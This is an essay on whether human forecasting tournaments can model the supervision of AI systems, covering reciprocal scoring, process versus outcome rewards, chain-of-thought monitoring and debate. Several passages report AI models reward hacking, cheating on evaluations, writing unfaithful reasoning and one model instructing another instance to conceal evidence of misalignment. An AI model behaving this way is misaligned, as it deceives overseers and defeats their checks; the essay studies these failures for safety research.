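One commenter on *Part 1* objected that a forecaster who thinks the judge is biased earns nothing for telling her so, whereas an ordinary employer could read the argument, change her mind and pay for it. Another commenter suggested that Van Nostrand and the recruited forecasters might have similar biases because they came from the same community. This could explain part of the forecasters' lead over the crowdworkers, since people who make the same mistakes as the judge would predict her more easily.

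### Asking for two answers

The organisers of the 2019 trial suggested asking forecasters for both a prediction of the judge's verdict and their own belief. The forecaster in the example would answer 20% for the verdict and 80% for their own belief. Someone who often predicts the judge correctly and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. The two answers wouldn't show who was right, but the platform could ask the judge to look again at the claims where good predictors disagreed with her.

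The weakness is that the platform has no outcome to score the second answer against. A forecaster could disagree with the judge just to look clever, or because of a political bias. If the platform paid for disagreements that the judge later accepted, the reward would again depend on persuading her.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a similar pairing for questions about threats to human survival. They call outcome-based scores the gold standard and scores based on other forecasters' judgements a silver standard. Whenever a question will take years to resolve, they would also ask each team to predict the other team's forecast, which they call "shadowing".

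Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's main argument is that forecasters learn from feedback and work harder when they expect it soon. A team that forecasts a pandemic 25 years away can find out within days how well it predicted the other team's forecast. Teams can also predict each other's opinions on matters that have no outcome, such as which questions are worth asking. The three researchers expect forecasts scored this way to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, but they have no data yet to support this projection.

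They also say that a silver-standard score must be shown to be credible, for example by reducing random variation between forecasts or by helping to predict events that do resolve. They admit that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and think the risk is greater in forecasts of policies' effects, where no outcome can expose the mistake. Quick feedback may make the problem worse, because the forecaster who reported 80% would learn within days that she was 60 points away from everyone else and might conclude that she had been wrong.

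The same problem would arise if AI systems took over the forecasting, as Gooen envisaged. Training a system to predict a human judge would reward it for reproducing the judge's mistakes, including any it could detect. Reciprocal scoring between two copies of one model would be no safer, because the copies would tend to make the same errors and therefore agree. Two models from different developers might agree less often, but they could still have learned the same mistake from the same sources.

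### Hiding the outcomes

Tournament organisers can measure how much damage these rewards do by using questions that will resolve, leaving the outcomes out of the rewards, and then comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. The first reciprocal-scoring experiment used a simple version of this method. The organisers of the 2019 trial considered using it for the trusted judge, with claims whose truth was already known and a judge who couldn't see the forecasters' comments.

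An average over ordinary questions could easily hide the shared-error problem. Suppose everyone is wrong in the same way on five questions out of 100, and the reward makes the best forecaster's Brier score worse by 0.36 on each. Her average over all 100 would worsen by only 0.018. A platform might reasonably conclude that the two rewards produce equally accurate forecasts, even if those five questions were the important ones.

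Organisers could therefore create the errors deliberately. They might ask about obscure past events and give everyone, including the judge, a misleading report from the time. A tenth of the forecasters would also receive the evidence that later corrected it. The organisers would then randomly assign each forecaster to be rewarded according to the outcome, the judge's verdict or the other team's median.

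The most important comparison would be between forecasters who had the extra evidence but were paid differently. Suppose those paid according to the outcome reported 80% on average, those paid for matching the judge reported 35%, and the judge and the other team were at 20%. Paying forecasters to match the judge would then have moved them three quarters of the way from 80% to the judge's mistaken 20%. Both groups would have seen the same documents, so the organisers could attribute the difference to the reward.

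The organisers could also let half the judges read the forecasters' comments. If the comments brought verdicts closer to the truth, forecasters would be helping the judges as intended. If the comments only brought verdicts closer to the forecasts, part of the apparent success in the 2019 trial might not be real.

Testing whether the results hold for questions about the distant future is harder. Participants in the first reciprocal-scoring experiment forecast less than a month ahead, and the superforecasters whose answers they predicted had earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon. Organisers could repeat the comparison with questions that take one month, one year and five years to resolve. If reciprocal scoring fell further behind outcome scoring as the horizon lengthened, that would be a strong reason not to rely on it for questions about 2100. If it did not, the case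 for using it would be stronger, though five years is much shorter than the rest of the century.

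## Supervising the reasoning: accountability, debate and persuasion

A platform that can't wait for an outcome can judge forecasters by how they reach their numbers. It can reward them for thorough research and clear explanations, or have two of them argue before a judge. Both methods depend on someone recognising good reasoning, and on forecasters not learning to make poor reasoning look good.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

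In the last year of the IARPA tournament, the Good Judgment Project evaluated some forecasters only on their reasoning. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the ten-month experiment, which involved 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions. It is the nearest thing to a real test of Sempere and Lawsen's idea, though nobody designed it with AI in mind. The experiment compared several ways of supervising forecasters and used the outcomes to check which worked best.

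Most earlier research supported judging people on their methods. In laboratory studies, people who had to answer for results became anxious and stuck to failing decisions, while those who had to explain their methods thought more carefully. But these studies usually lasted a single session, and their tasks had a known best method, unlike forecasting a coup.

All the forecasters in the main experiment took the same 90-minute online course, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before. The organisers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

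- The outcome group answered only for accuracy, and received a Brier score whenever a question resolved.
- The process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100. Half of it measured four habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years: making more forecasts per question, citing more links, opening more news stories and writing more long comments. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated the written justifications for usefulness and for how well they applied the course.
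- The hybrid group answered equally for both.

On average, about 11 people rated each justification without seeing the probability that went with it. The organisers explained the general method behind the habit score but not which habits counted, which made the score harder to exploit.

A fourth group was not held accountable for anything. The organisers recruited these forecasters separately, through press coverage of the tournament, and gave them no training, so the comparison with them is less reliable. The table gives Brier scores on the doubled scale, where the worst possible score is 2.

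| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often reading a justification led someone to change their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| No accountability | 0.41 | not reported |

The gap between the outcome and process groups is too large to attribute to chance, and it grew during the season. The gap between individual forecasters in the two groups was much smaller, about 0.02, and disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. One possible explanation is that people who follow the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which don't cancel out when the platform averages their forecasts.

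Chang and colleagues concluded that being accountable for outcomes makes forecasters more accurate. However, differences in recruitment might explain the fourth group's poor score. Training probably doesn't, because outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well with and without it. The benefit of accountability seems to depend on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made performance worse.

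### Persuasive explanations from less accurate forecasters

The process group did better at sharing knowledge. Its justifications led readers to change their forecasts 29% more often than the outcome group's did. When readers changed a forecast, the new one was more accurate 85% of the time, and there was no sign that this depended on which group had written the justification. So if 1,000 people read a justification from the process group, about 90 would improve their forecasts and 16 would make them worse, compared with about 70 and 12 for the outcome group.

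This is good for a platform meant to help forecasters learn from one another. But a supervisor who has to decide whom to trust should be worried, because the group that wrote the most persuasive justifications made the least accurate forecasts of the three.

The reason the process group did worse is unclear. In all three groups, forecasters who said they had used the course's principles were more accurate, so the process group wasn't just making a show of following them. But these habits may not have caused the accuracy. Careful people may update their forecasts often because they are careful, and rewarding other people for frequent updates won't make them careful. The raters also couldn't see the probabilities, so the process score gave forecasters no reason to prefer 70% to 90%. The process group also got its scores only once a month, while the outcome group got about three a month.

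Chang and colleagues accept that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. But these forecasters also had an advantage, because they still found out how each question was resolved and could learn from that. On a question about the next century, they would have had only the raters' opinions.

### Rewarding steps or answers

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. They can reward only the final answer (outcome supervision) or each step of the reasoning (process supervision).

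Rewarding individual steps has worked well in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained to grade solutions using labels on individual steps with models trained using labels on whole solutions. Each grader picked the attempt it rated highest out of 500 at each problem, and those trained on steps picked better regardless of the amount of training data. The best of them picked correct solutions to 78% of the test problems, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). That paper raises the question of whether the method would work as well in medicine or law, where errors are less clear-cut.

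This is consistent with the tournament result. A reader can check a line of algebra, but there is no agreed way to check whether a general's speech should move a forecast from 30% to 40%. Also, the graders in the mathematics experiment only chose among finished solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions could not learn which ones the graders tended to choose.

Outcomes have their own drawbacks as a training signal. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a 70% chance, and its reward is 1 minus its Brier score. It gets 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, for the same forecast. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four forecasts of each event, and training favours those that score better than the average of the four. If the event happened, the highest forecast always scores best, however poor its reasoning. Over many different events these errors tend to cancel, but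 a model that sees the same events repeatedly may learn the answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and proposes rewarding consistent reasoning as well.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) left outcomes out of the reward entirely. Their forecasting model searches the web and periodically summarizes its evidence and current probabilities. A second model grades each stretch of work from 0 to 1 for its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Serious faults, such as an invented fact, result in a reward of −1. Unlike the tournament's raters, the grader receives the probabilities and checks whether the evidence supports them.

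On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public test for AI forecasters, this training improved the model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training algorithm, but only to 0.176 with another. On 126 questions from Polymarket, the better version's score improved from 0.162 to 0.147. It picked the right side on 97 of those questions, down from 98, so the gain came from better-judged probabilities. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it can't show which reward works better.

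Chai and colleagues also prove that grading the work directly can reduce the noise in training without changing its average direction. In the example above, a grader who recognised a sound 70% forecast would give 0.79 every time, which is the average of 0.91 and 0.51 weighted by their probabilities. But the proof assumes that the grades match, on average, the rewards the outcomes would have brought, and a supervisor who knows less than the model can't be sure that they do.

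They defend the method with an analysis of 150 attempts at 30 live questions, in which attempts with flawed reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as the others. They conclude that outcomes can't expose bad reasoning. But the result could also mean that the flaws they identified made little difference to the forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to show which explanation is right.

### When the visible reasoning is rewarded

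Other attempts to reward reasoning have gone badly. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps early in the development of its R1 model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether one was correct, and thought that using a model as the judge would inevitably lead to reward hacking (earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned). *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many designs for step rewards, tried on three sizes of model, all failed.

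A reward can also favour reasoning that only sounds careful. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model trained under an AI judge often adopted an informal, self-questioning style, perhaps because the judge rated that style as careful reasoning. Two separate AI judges gave higher ratings to the reasoning of another model, whose steps a fixed program could check.

A model's reasoning may read well and still not be what produced its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that models trained with rewards for the whole chain of thought favored unfaithful responses over faithful ones. Training on outcomes avoids this pressure, but the gains in faithfulness level off well before the reasoning is fully faithful.

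Faithful reasoning is hard to train by rewarding it directly. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when disturbing its reasoning changed its behaviour, on the theory that the model must then be using the reasoning, but faithfulness did not improve. One explanation is that a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

One important parallel with the tournament is that a supervisor who rewards reasoning gets more of the qualities she can recognise, and these may not be the ones that make answers accurate. The tournament's process group wrote more persuasive justifications, and the model under the AI judge wrote in a style the judge seemed to rate highly.

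A forecaster thinks privately and then writes a justification for others to read, whereas a model's chain of thought is often part of how it finds the answer. A rater's score may influence how the forecaster thinks, but she can still think one way and write another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that if a model is rewarded only for its answer, the main pressure on its chain of thought is to help reach that answer, so a supervisor may be able to read the chain of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares such reasoning to a person's private thoughts.

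A forecaster's justification is therefore most like the explanation a model gives with its answer. The model's unrewarded chain of thought is more like the forecaster's private thoughts, which the raters never saw. A developer can read a chain of thought without rewarding it, but a tournament has no good way to test that form of supervision.

Keeping the chain of thought separate from the reward takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward when Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

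Developers have tried hybrids too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a method that discards training examples in which the quality of the reasoning doesn't match the final result, such as a right answer from bad working. That makes sense for mathematics, but applying it naively to forecasts would teach a model to be overconfident. Suppose the model makes a hundred well-reasoned forecasts of 70%, and 30 of the events don't happen. If the developer discards those 30 as mismatches, every 70% forecast left in the training data will have come true. The tournament's hybrid group avoided this problem because it received both scores on everything it did.

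### Debate and the ability of the judge

Debate rests on the hope that a judge who can't assess a piece of reasoning alone will do better when an opposing debater points out its flaws. The judge picks the debater who gave her the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states the central hypothesis of debate, which is that if both sides play as well as possible, making whatever arguments are most convincing to the judge, the resulting answers will be true and useful. The judge only has to follow the arguments and check some of the facts, without thinking of the arguments herself.

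Irving and Askell illustrate this with a choice between Alaska and Bali for a holiday. The debater for Alaska objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The debater for Bali replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and the debater for Alaska has no answer. She could have made many other arguments, about heat, cost or jet lag. But if she is skilled and chose the passport as her best argument, the judge can infer that the others would have failed too. A short debate can thus stand in for a very large number of possible ones. The inference fails if the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win.

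Irving and Askell also conjecture that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability. Better debaters would improve the judgments of someone who changes her mind when her bias is exposed, but worsen those of someone who enjoys having her bias confirmed, because the most convincing debater would exploit it. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it.

Majority voting has a similar threshold. If 11 judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each judge is right only 40% of the time. It is an open question whether debate works like this. Irving and Askell call their threshold an intuition and say it might differ so much from question to question that even strong judges would often fall below it.

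In one of their own informal trials, two experts debated a problem in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know this and so never corrected her. In the next debate, the judges could ask questions, and all of them identified the honest expert.

### What the debate experiments found

The first larger experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing cases for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them, although short extracts from the text did help. A follow-up the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension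 Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and again found no improvement in accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges hadn't read the text and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

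The errors also suggest that more skilful participants would reduce errors in debates and increase them in consultancies. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer with skill. In consultancies, 52% of the errors occurred because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful expert would be better at obscuring it.

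Researchers have since replaced the human debaters with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of hidden-text question. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker AI models from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates and found that this made AI judges more accurate. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

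These findings support the hypothesis about optimal play, but mostly for questions whose answer lies in a text that the judge can't see. A good quotation can settle such a question. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Forecasting is a hard case for debate because no document contains the answer when the debate takes place.

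### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, to forecast threats to human survival. Over four months, participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams that exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered incentives for participants to share their best arguments, and used reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers would not be known for a long time.

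The experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median expert's final forecast was a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The organisers later suggested that participants had looked for evidence to confirm their views because no outcome would come soon enough to prove them wrong. As evidence, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were. This explanation fits the accountability experiment, where forecasters did best when they knew that outcomes would expose their mistakes.

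But people can have good reasons for not changing their minds. Participants who already knew the main arguments would learn little from hearing them again. The two groups may also have started from different assumptions. Someone who starts from how rarely species like ours have died out will find a novel argument about AI less convincing than someone who starts from how fast the technology is advancing. Reciprocal scoring also gave participants a reason to understand the other side's forecasts but no reason to adopt them.

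Shallow engagement is another possible explanation, though a follow-up makes it less likely to be the main one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

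Neither project shows that debate fails as a method of supervision, because neither had a judge whose accuracy anyone could measure. Debate only requires the debaters to help a judge, not to convince each other, and agreement between them wouldn't have shown who was right.

### A debate about an open question

A tournament could supply both a judge and, eventually, an outcome. Organisers would choose questions that were due to resolve within a few months, and run each debate as follows:

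1. Two forecasters with good records research the question, and each privately records a probability.
2. The organisers draw lots to decide who argues that the event will happen and who argues that it won't.
3. A judge who knows little about the subject, and can't see the platform's forecasts, states a probability.
4. The forecasters exchange arguments and sources in writing. The judge can question them both, then states a new probability.
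5. The organisers pay each forecaster in proportion to the probability the judge finally gives to her side. When the question resolves, they pay the judge according to her Brier score.

The judge does best by reporting what she believes. The forecasters' payments always add up to the same amount, so one can gain only if the other loses, as in the debates that Irving and Askell proposed.

Other judges would answer the same questions after reading only one advocate's arguments, or only the sources. The organisers would also score the average of the two private probabilities. If the judge did no better than that average, the platform could skip the debate and ask the forecasters for their probabilities, at least if they had no reason to mislead it.

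In this design, unlike in the reading experiments, neither advocate is necessarily wrong. If the evidence supports a 70% chance, both have true and relevant things to say, and the judge should end up at 70%. The main danger may be that two equally skilled advocates leave her too close to 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 90% and she settles on 60%, even though neither advocate told her anything false. Her expected Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.09 if she had said 90%.

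Before any question resolved, the organisers could check whether judges were responding to the evidence or to the advocates' skill by having the advocates swap sides in front of a second judge. Suppose Anna argues that an event will happen, Ben argues that it won't, and the first judge says 75%. They then swap sides, and the second judge says 45%. If this happened repeatedly, the judges would be responding to Anna's skill more than to the evidence. Comparing judges with different forecasting records would test the threshold conjecture, which predicts that debate helps the best judges and misleads the worst.

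The outcome of a single question reveals much less. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance, and one debate leads its judge to 70% while another misleads its judge into saying 40%.

| | Judge who says 70% | Judge who says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The misled judge gets the better score three times in ten. In those cases, an organiser who rewarded the "winning" arguments after each question would be rewarding the misleading ones.

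Even when the event happens, the organiser should change her mind only a little. If she first thought that 70% and 40% were equally likely to be the right probability, she should now give 70% a chance of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. If the event doesn't happen, she should give 70% a chance of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 33%, and so lean towards the wrong conclusion if 70% was right.

A crowd's forecast can be a better guide than one outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* makes this point about training data, and suggests that a forecast made after a question has been open for a while may sometimes be better still, because some of the uncertainty has been resolved by then. The organisers could therefore compare each judge's probability with the forecast of a separate crowd of skilled forecasters a few weeks later. But if the judge and the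 crowd shared a mistake, this comparison would reward it, and only the outcomes of many questions could reveal it.

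## How human forecasters differ from trained systems

Using people as stand-ins for AI assumes the two are similar, an assumption Sempere and Lawsen themselves qualified. They wrote that platforms don't quite train forecasters from scratch and that forecasters are "merely repurposed or incentivized".

### Where the motives come from

Human forecasters enter a tournament with their own motives, while an AI system's motives may be created by the rewards used in its training. A tournament can therefore show how existing motives respond to a reward, but not how a reward creates motives.

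AI developers rarely start from nothing either, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. They usually begin with a model that has learned to predict text written by people, then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to adapt that model to particular tasks.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and the change can spread to other behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that teaching models to exploit flaws in their rewards also caused some other kinds of misaligned behaviour. It would be surprising if learning to exaggerate early probabilities made a human forecaster less honest with her colleagues, so tournaments are a poor place to look for this kind of spillover.

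### Three ways a score changes behaviour

A score can change what people do even if they don't intend to exploit it. Lagerros (2019), in *Unconscious Economics*, describes three ways incentives work, using the example of video makers who earn money from views. Some deliberately write titles that attract clicks. Others make videos they like, notice which ones do well, and make more of those. A third group changes nothing, but those whose natural style attracts clicks gain an audience, and the rest find it harder to compete.

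All three could happen on a forecasting site that rewards people for overstating the chance of an early event, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Route | What happens on the forecasting site | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious choice | A forecaster works out the formula and enters a high early probability. | A model reasons, during a task, about how to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. |
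| Learning from the score | She happens to start high, scores well, and starts high again next time. | Reinforcement learning |
| Selection | She has always expected too much change, and the score moves her up the rankings. | A developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best. |

Learning from the score most resembles training, and Lagerros calls it "reinforcement learning". In both, behaviour that happened to score well becomes more frequent, whether or not anyone understands why. Lagerros thinks selection is probably more important than conscious choice, and that learning from feedback may be too. He supports this with everyday examples but has no measurements.

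Selection can have a large effect without changing how anyone forecasts. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 forecasters exaggerate out of habit, and a flawed score makes each of them five times as likely as an honest forecaster to reach the top 20. About seven of the top 20 will then be exaggerators. If everyone copied a randomly chosen member of the top 20 before each new season, the number would rise to about 15 in the next season and 19 in the one after. Each round might take a year in a tournament, while a training run repeats a similar process many times, with each round starting from whatever the last one rewarded.

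Forecasters' motives have a different origin from those of trained systems, but this matters less than it first appears, at least for exploits that people can adopt gradually without planning to. Organisers who want to imitate training should hide the scoring formula and show forecasters only their scores. Forecasters who study the formula and plan an exploit are a better model of an AI system that reasons about its reward.

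### Habit or calculation

AI models now exploit the way they are scored often enough to spoil measurements of their abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the attempts that involved cheating.

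| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. After discarding the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it, but this is little reason to doubt a finding that reflects badly on OpenAI's model.

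Researchers disagree about why models search for leaked answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and tried increasingly specialised methods. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" picked up in training environments that did leak answers.

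*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes instead that reward hacking results from capable models optimising an imperfect measure, whatever the details of their training. It tested language models in simple simulated worlds where each task had a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Leading models earned high visible rewards but did badly on the hidden goal, although they had received no training on these tasks.

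The second experiment doesn't rule out Gui's explanation, because a model that has never trained on these simulated worlds may still have habits from training on other tasks. There is also some direct evidence that training matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in a set of test tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. The review calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from a single family of models.

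If models mostly work out their exploits on the spot, a clever forecaster looking for loopholes is a reasonable stand-in for an AI system. If they mostly act out of habit, a better stand-in would be someone who has been scored by a flawed rule for months and then moves to a sound one. Organisers could test how long such habits last in people by scoring a group under the early-closing flaw for six months, then announcing the repaired rule. People would be poor models of the habit Gui describes if they stopped exaggerating within a week, and better ones if they continued for months.

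### Knowing more and being more able

Forecasters know more than a platform's staff but are not more intelligent, so no tournament can reproduce the gap between a much more capable AI system and its supervisors.

However, supervision can fail well before the gap gets that wide. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell write that a system may give plausible answers with hidden errors even if it surpasses people only in a narrow field. They add that the system need not intend to deceive anyone, because a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people approve of. Forecasters can also give plausible answers with hidden errors, but the lack of an independent notion of truth is harder to reproduce with them, because they have their own beliefs about what will happen, whatever the judge would like to hear.

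Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons between methods would carry over to AI even if absolute success rates did not. A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted this, arguing that advanced AI systems will probably have very different strengths and weaknesses from people, so the form of debate that works best with human debaters may not work best for AI.

Suppose judges are right 80% of the time after an ordinary debate, and 90% of the time if they can also demand rapid answers, because human liars hesitate. An AI debater might lie without hesitating. The rapid questions would then gain nothing and would take time that judges could have spent checking sources, so the ordinary debate could be better. Researchers who test only people could also make the opposite mistake and drop a rule that is needed for AI debaters. A limit on the number of arguments might make no difference between people,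 who soon run out of things to say, but be essential against a system that can produce 500 plausible objections in a minute.

The reader contrasted the proposal with an earlier experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out of confinement. Yudkowsky wanted to show that confinement in general was not safe enough, and one persuasive person is enough to show that, since a more persuasive AI could presumably do the same. It would be harder to use a human stand-in to choose the best of several kinds of confinement, because the person would have to fail at the same things as an AI.

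The same reader accepted that results with people would still be useful if researchers could safely answer the remaining questions by testing real AI systems. But the reader wanted Irving and Askell to say more about why such tests would be safe.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that people have thousands of years of experience with the ways human intelligence goes wrong, but AI has different skills, connects to other systems in different ways and changes much faster. This speed is a practical problem for tournaments. The Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment lasted ten months, and AI developers may release several new models with different strengths in that time.

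### The number of attempts

Sempere and Lawsen note that a forecaster must make more than 100 forecasts on Good Judgment Open to qualify as a superforecaster. By contrast, an AI system that beats people at a game has usually played itself millions of times, according to the introduction to a 2018 talk by Askell. With so many attempts, a system can find exploits that no individual forecaster would.

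A large crowd of forecasters partly makes up for how few forecasts each person makes. Suppose people stumble on a certain exploit once in every 10,000 forecasts. Someone who makes 300 forecasts has only about a 3% chance of finding it, but 1,000 such people will find it about 30 times. Each finder, though, sees one unusually good score and may not notice what caused it, or may keep the trick to herself. The other forecasters carry on as before, whereas in training every success makes the same behaviour more likely in all later attempts.

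Training can also pick up gains too small for a person to bother with. Under Metaculus's prize formula, a forecaster might raise her expected prize by 0.02% by slightly exaggerating her forecast. A training algorithm has no such threshold, although it still has to detect the gain among random variation in the scores.

In forecasting, that takes a lot of questions. Suppose all the events are independent and have a true probability p, and someone's reports are always off by d in the same direction. The number of questions needed before an honest forecaster's average lead in Brier score reaches twice its standard error is

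n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

For events with a 70% chance, detecting an exaggeration of 20 percentage points takes 84 questions, and detecting one of two points takes 8,400. Making more attempts at the same questions doesn't help much, because the outcomes stay the same. A developer training a model to forecast would therefore run short of resolved questions long before running short of attempts. In programming tasks, by contrast, a program that passes an automatic test through a loophole will usually pass again, so a few successes may be enough to reinforce the behaviour.

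Tournaments therefore resemble training with slow, noisy rewards more than training with quick, reliable ones. Organisers could narrow the gap by asking about invented events that have known probabilities and resolve immediately. At five seconds a question, a player could answer 8,400 questions in about 12 hours.

Irving and Askell faced a similar problem with human debaters, who may lie badly for lack of practice. They suggested training the debaters, letting them practise against each other and selecting those who won most often. They warned that even then, experimenters couldn't be sure that no better strategy existed.

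### Copies of one model

No two forecasters are the same, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model with identical internal settings. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of averaging their forecasts. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, this is about five. With 100 copies of a model and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.2, so the other 99 copies add very little.

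Copies of a model might help each other evade supervision. METR reports that in some of OpenAI's internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Human forecasters can collude too, but a relative score makes them rivals, and they usually have to find a partner, agree on a plan and trust each other to keep quiet.

Copies of a model don't always cooperate. In the debate experiments that trained models against themselves, each side's reward depended on beating the other, and the judges' accuracy improved. A developer can therefore use the reward to set copies against each other, though it is less clear how well this would work if both sides could gain by deceiving the judge together.

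The closest human equivalent to many copies of a model is one person with many accounts. Sempere and Lawsen treat this as a form of attack, but an experiment could allow it. Organisers could let some participants secretly control ten accounts each, pay them for their combined score, and see whether the platform's staff could tell these accounts from independent ones. The accounts would share an aim and a set of beliefs, as copies of a model may. But one person would have to operate them in turn, whereas copies of a model can all act at once.

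### Reputation, norms and law

People have reasons besides other forecasters' disapproval to avoid exploiting a flawed score. A forecaster with years of good scores under her own name has a reputation to lose, and someone who forges an email or threatens a journalist may face a police investigation.

*Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a reason to take these restraints seriously. It argues that human societies get people to behave well through formal and informal institutions, rather than by giving everyone the same innate preferences. These institutions establish which behaviour is acceptable, and people adjust what they do. If so, a tournament tests a score together with the society around it, and the score may work much worse without that society.

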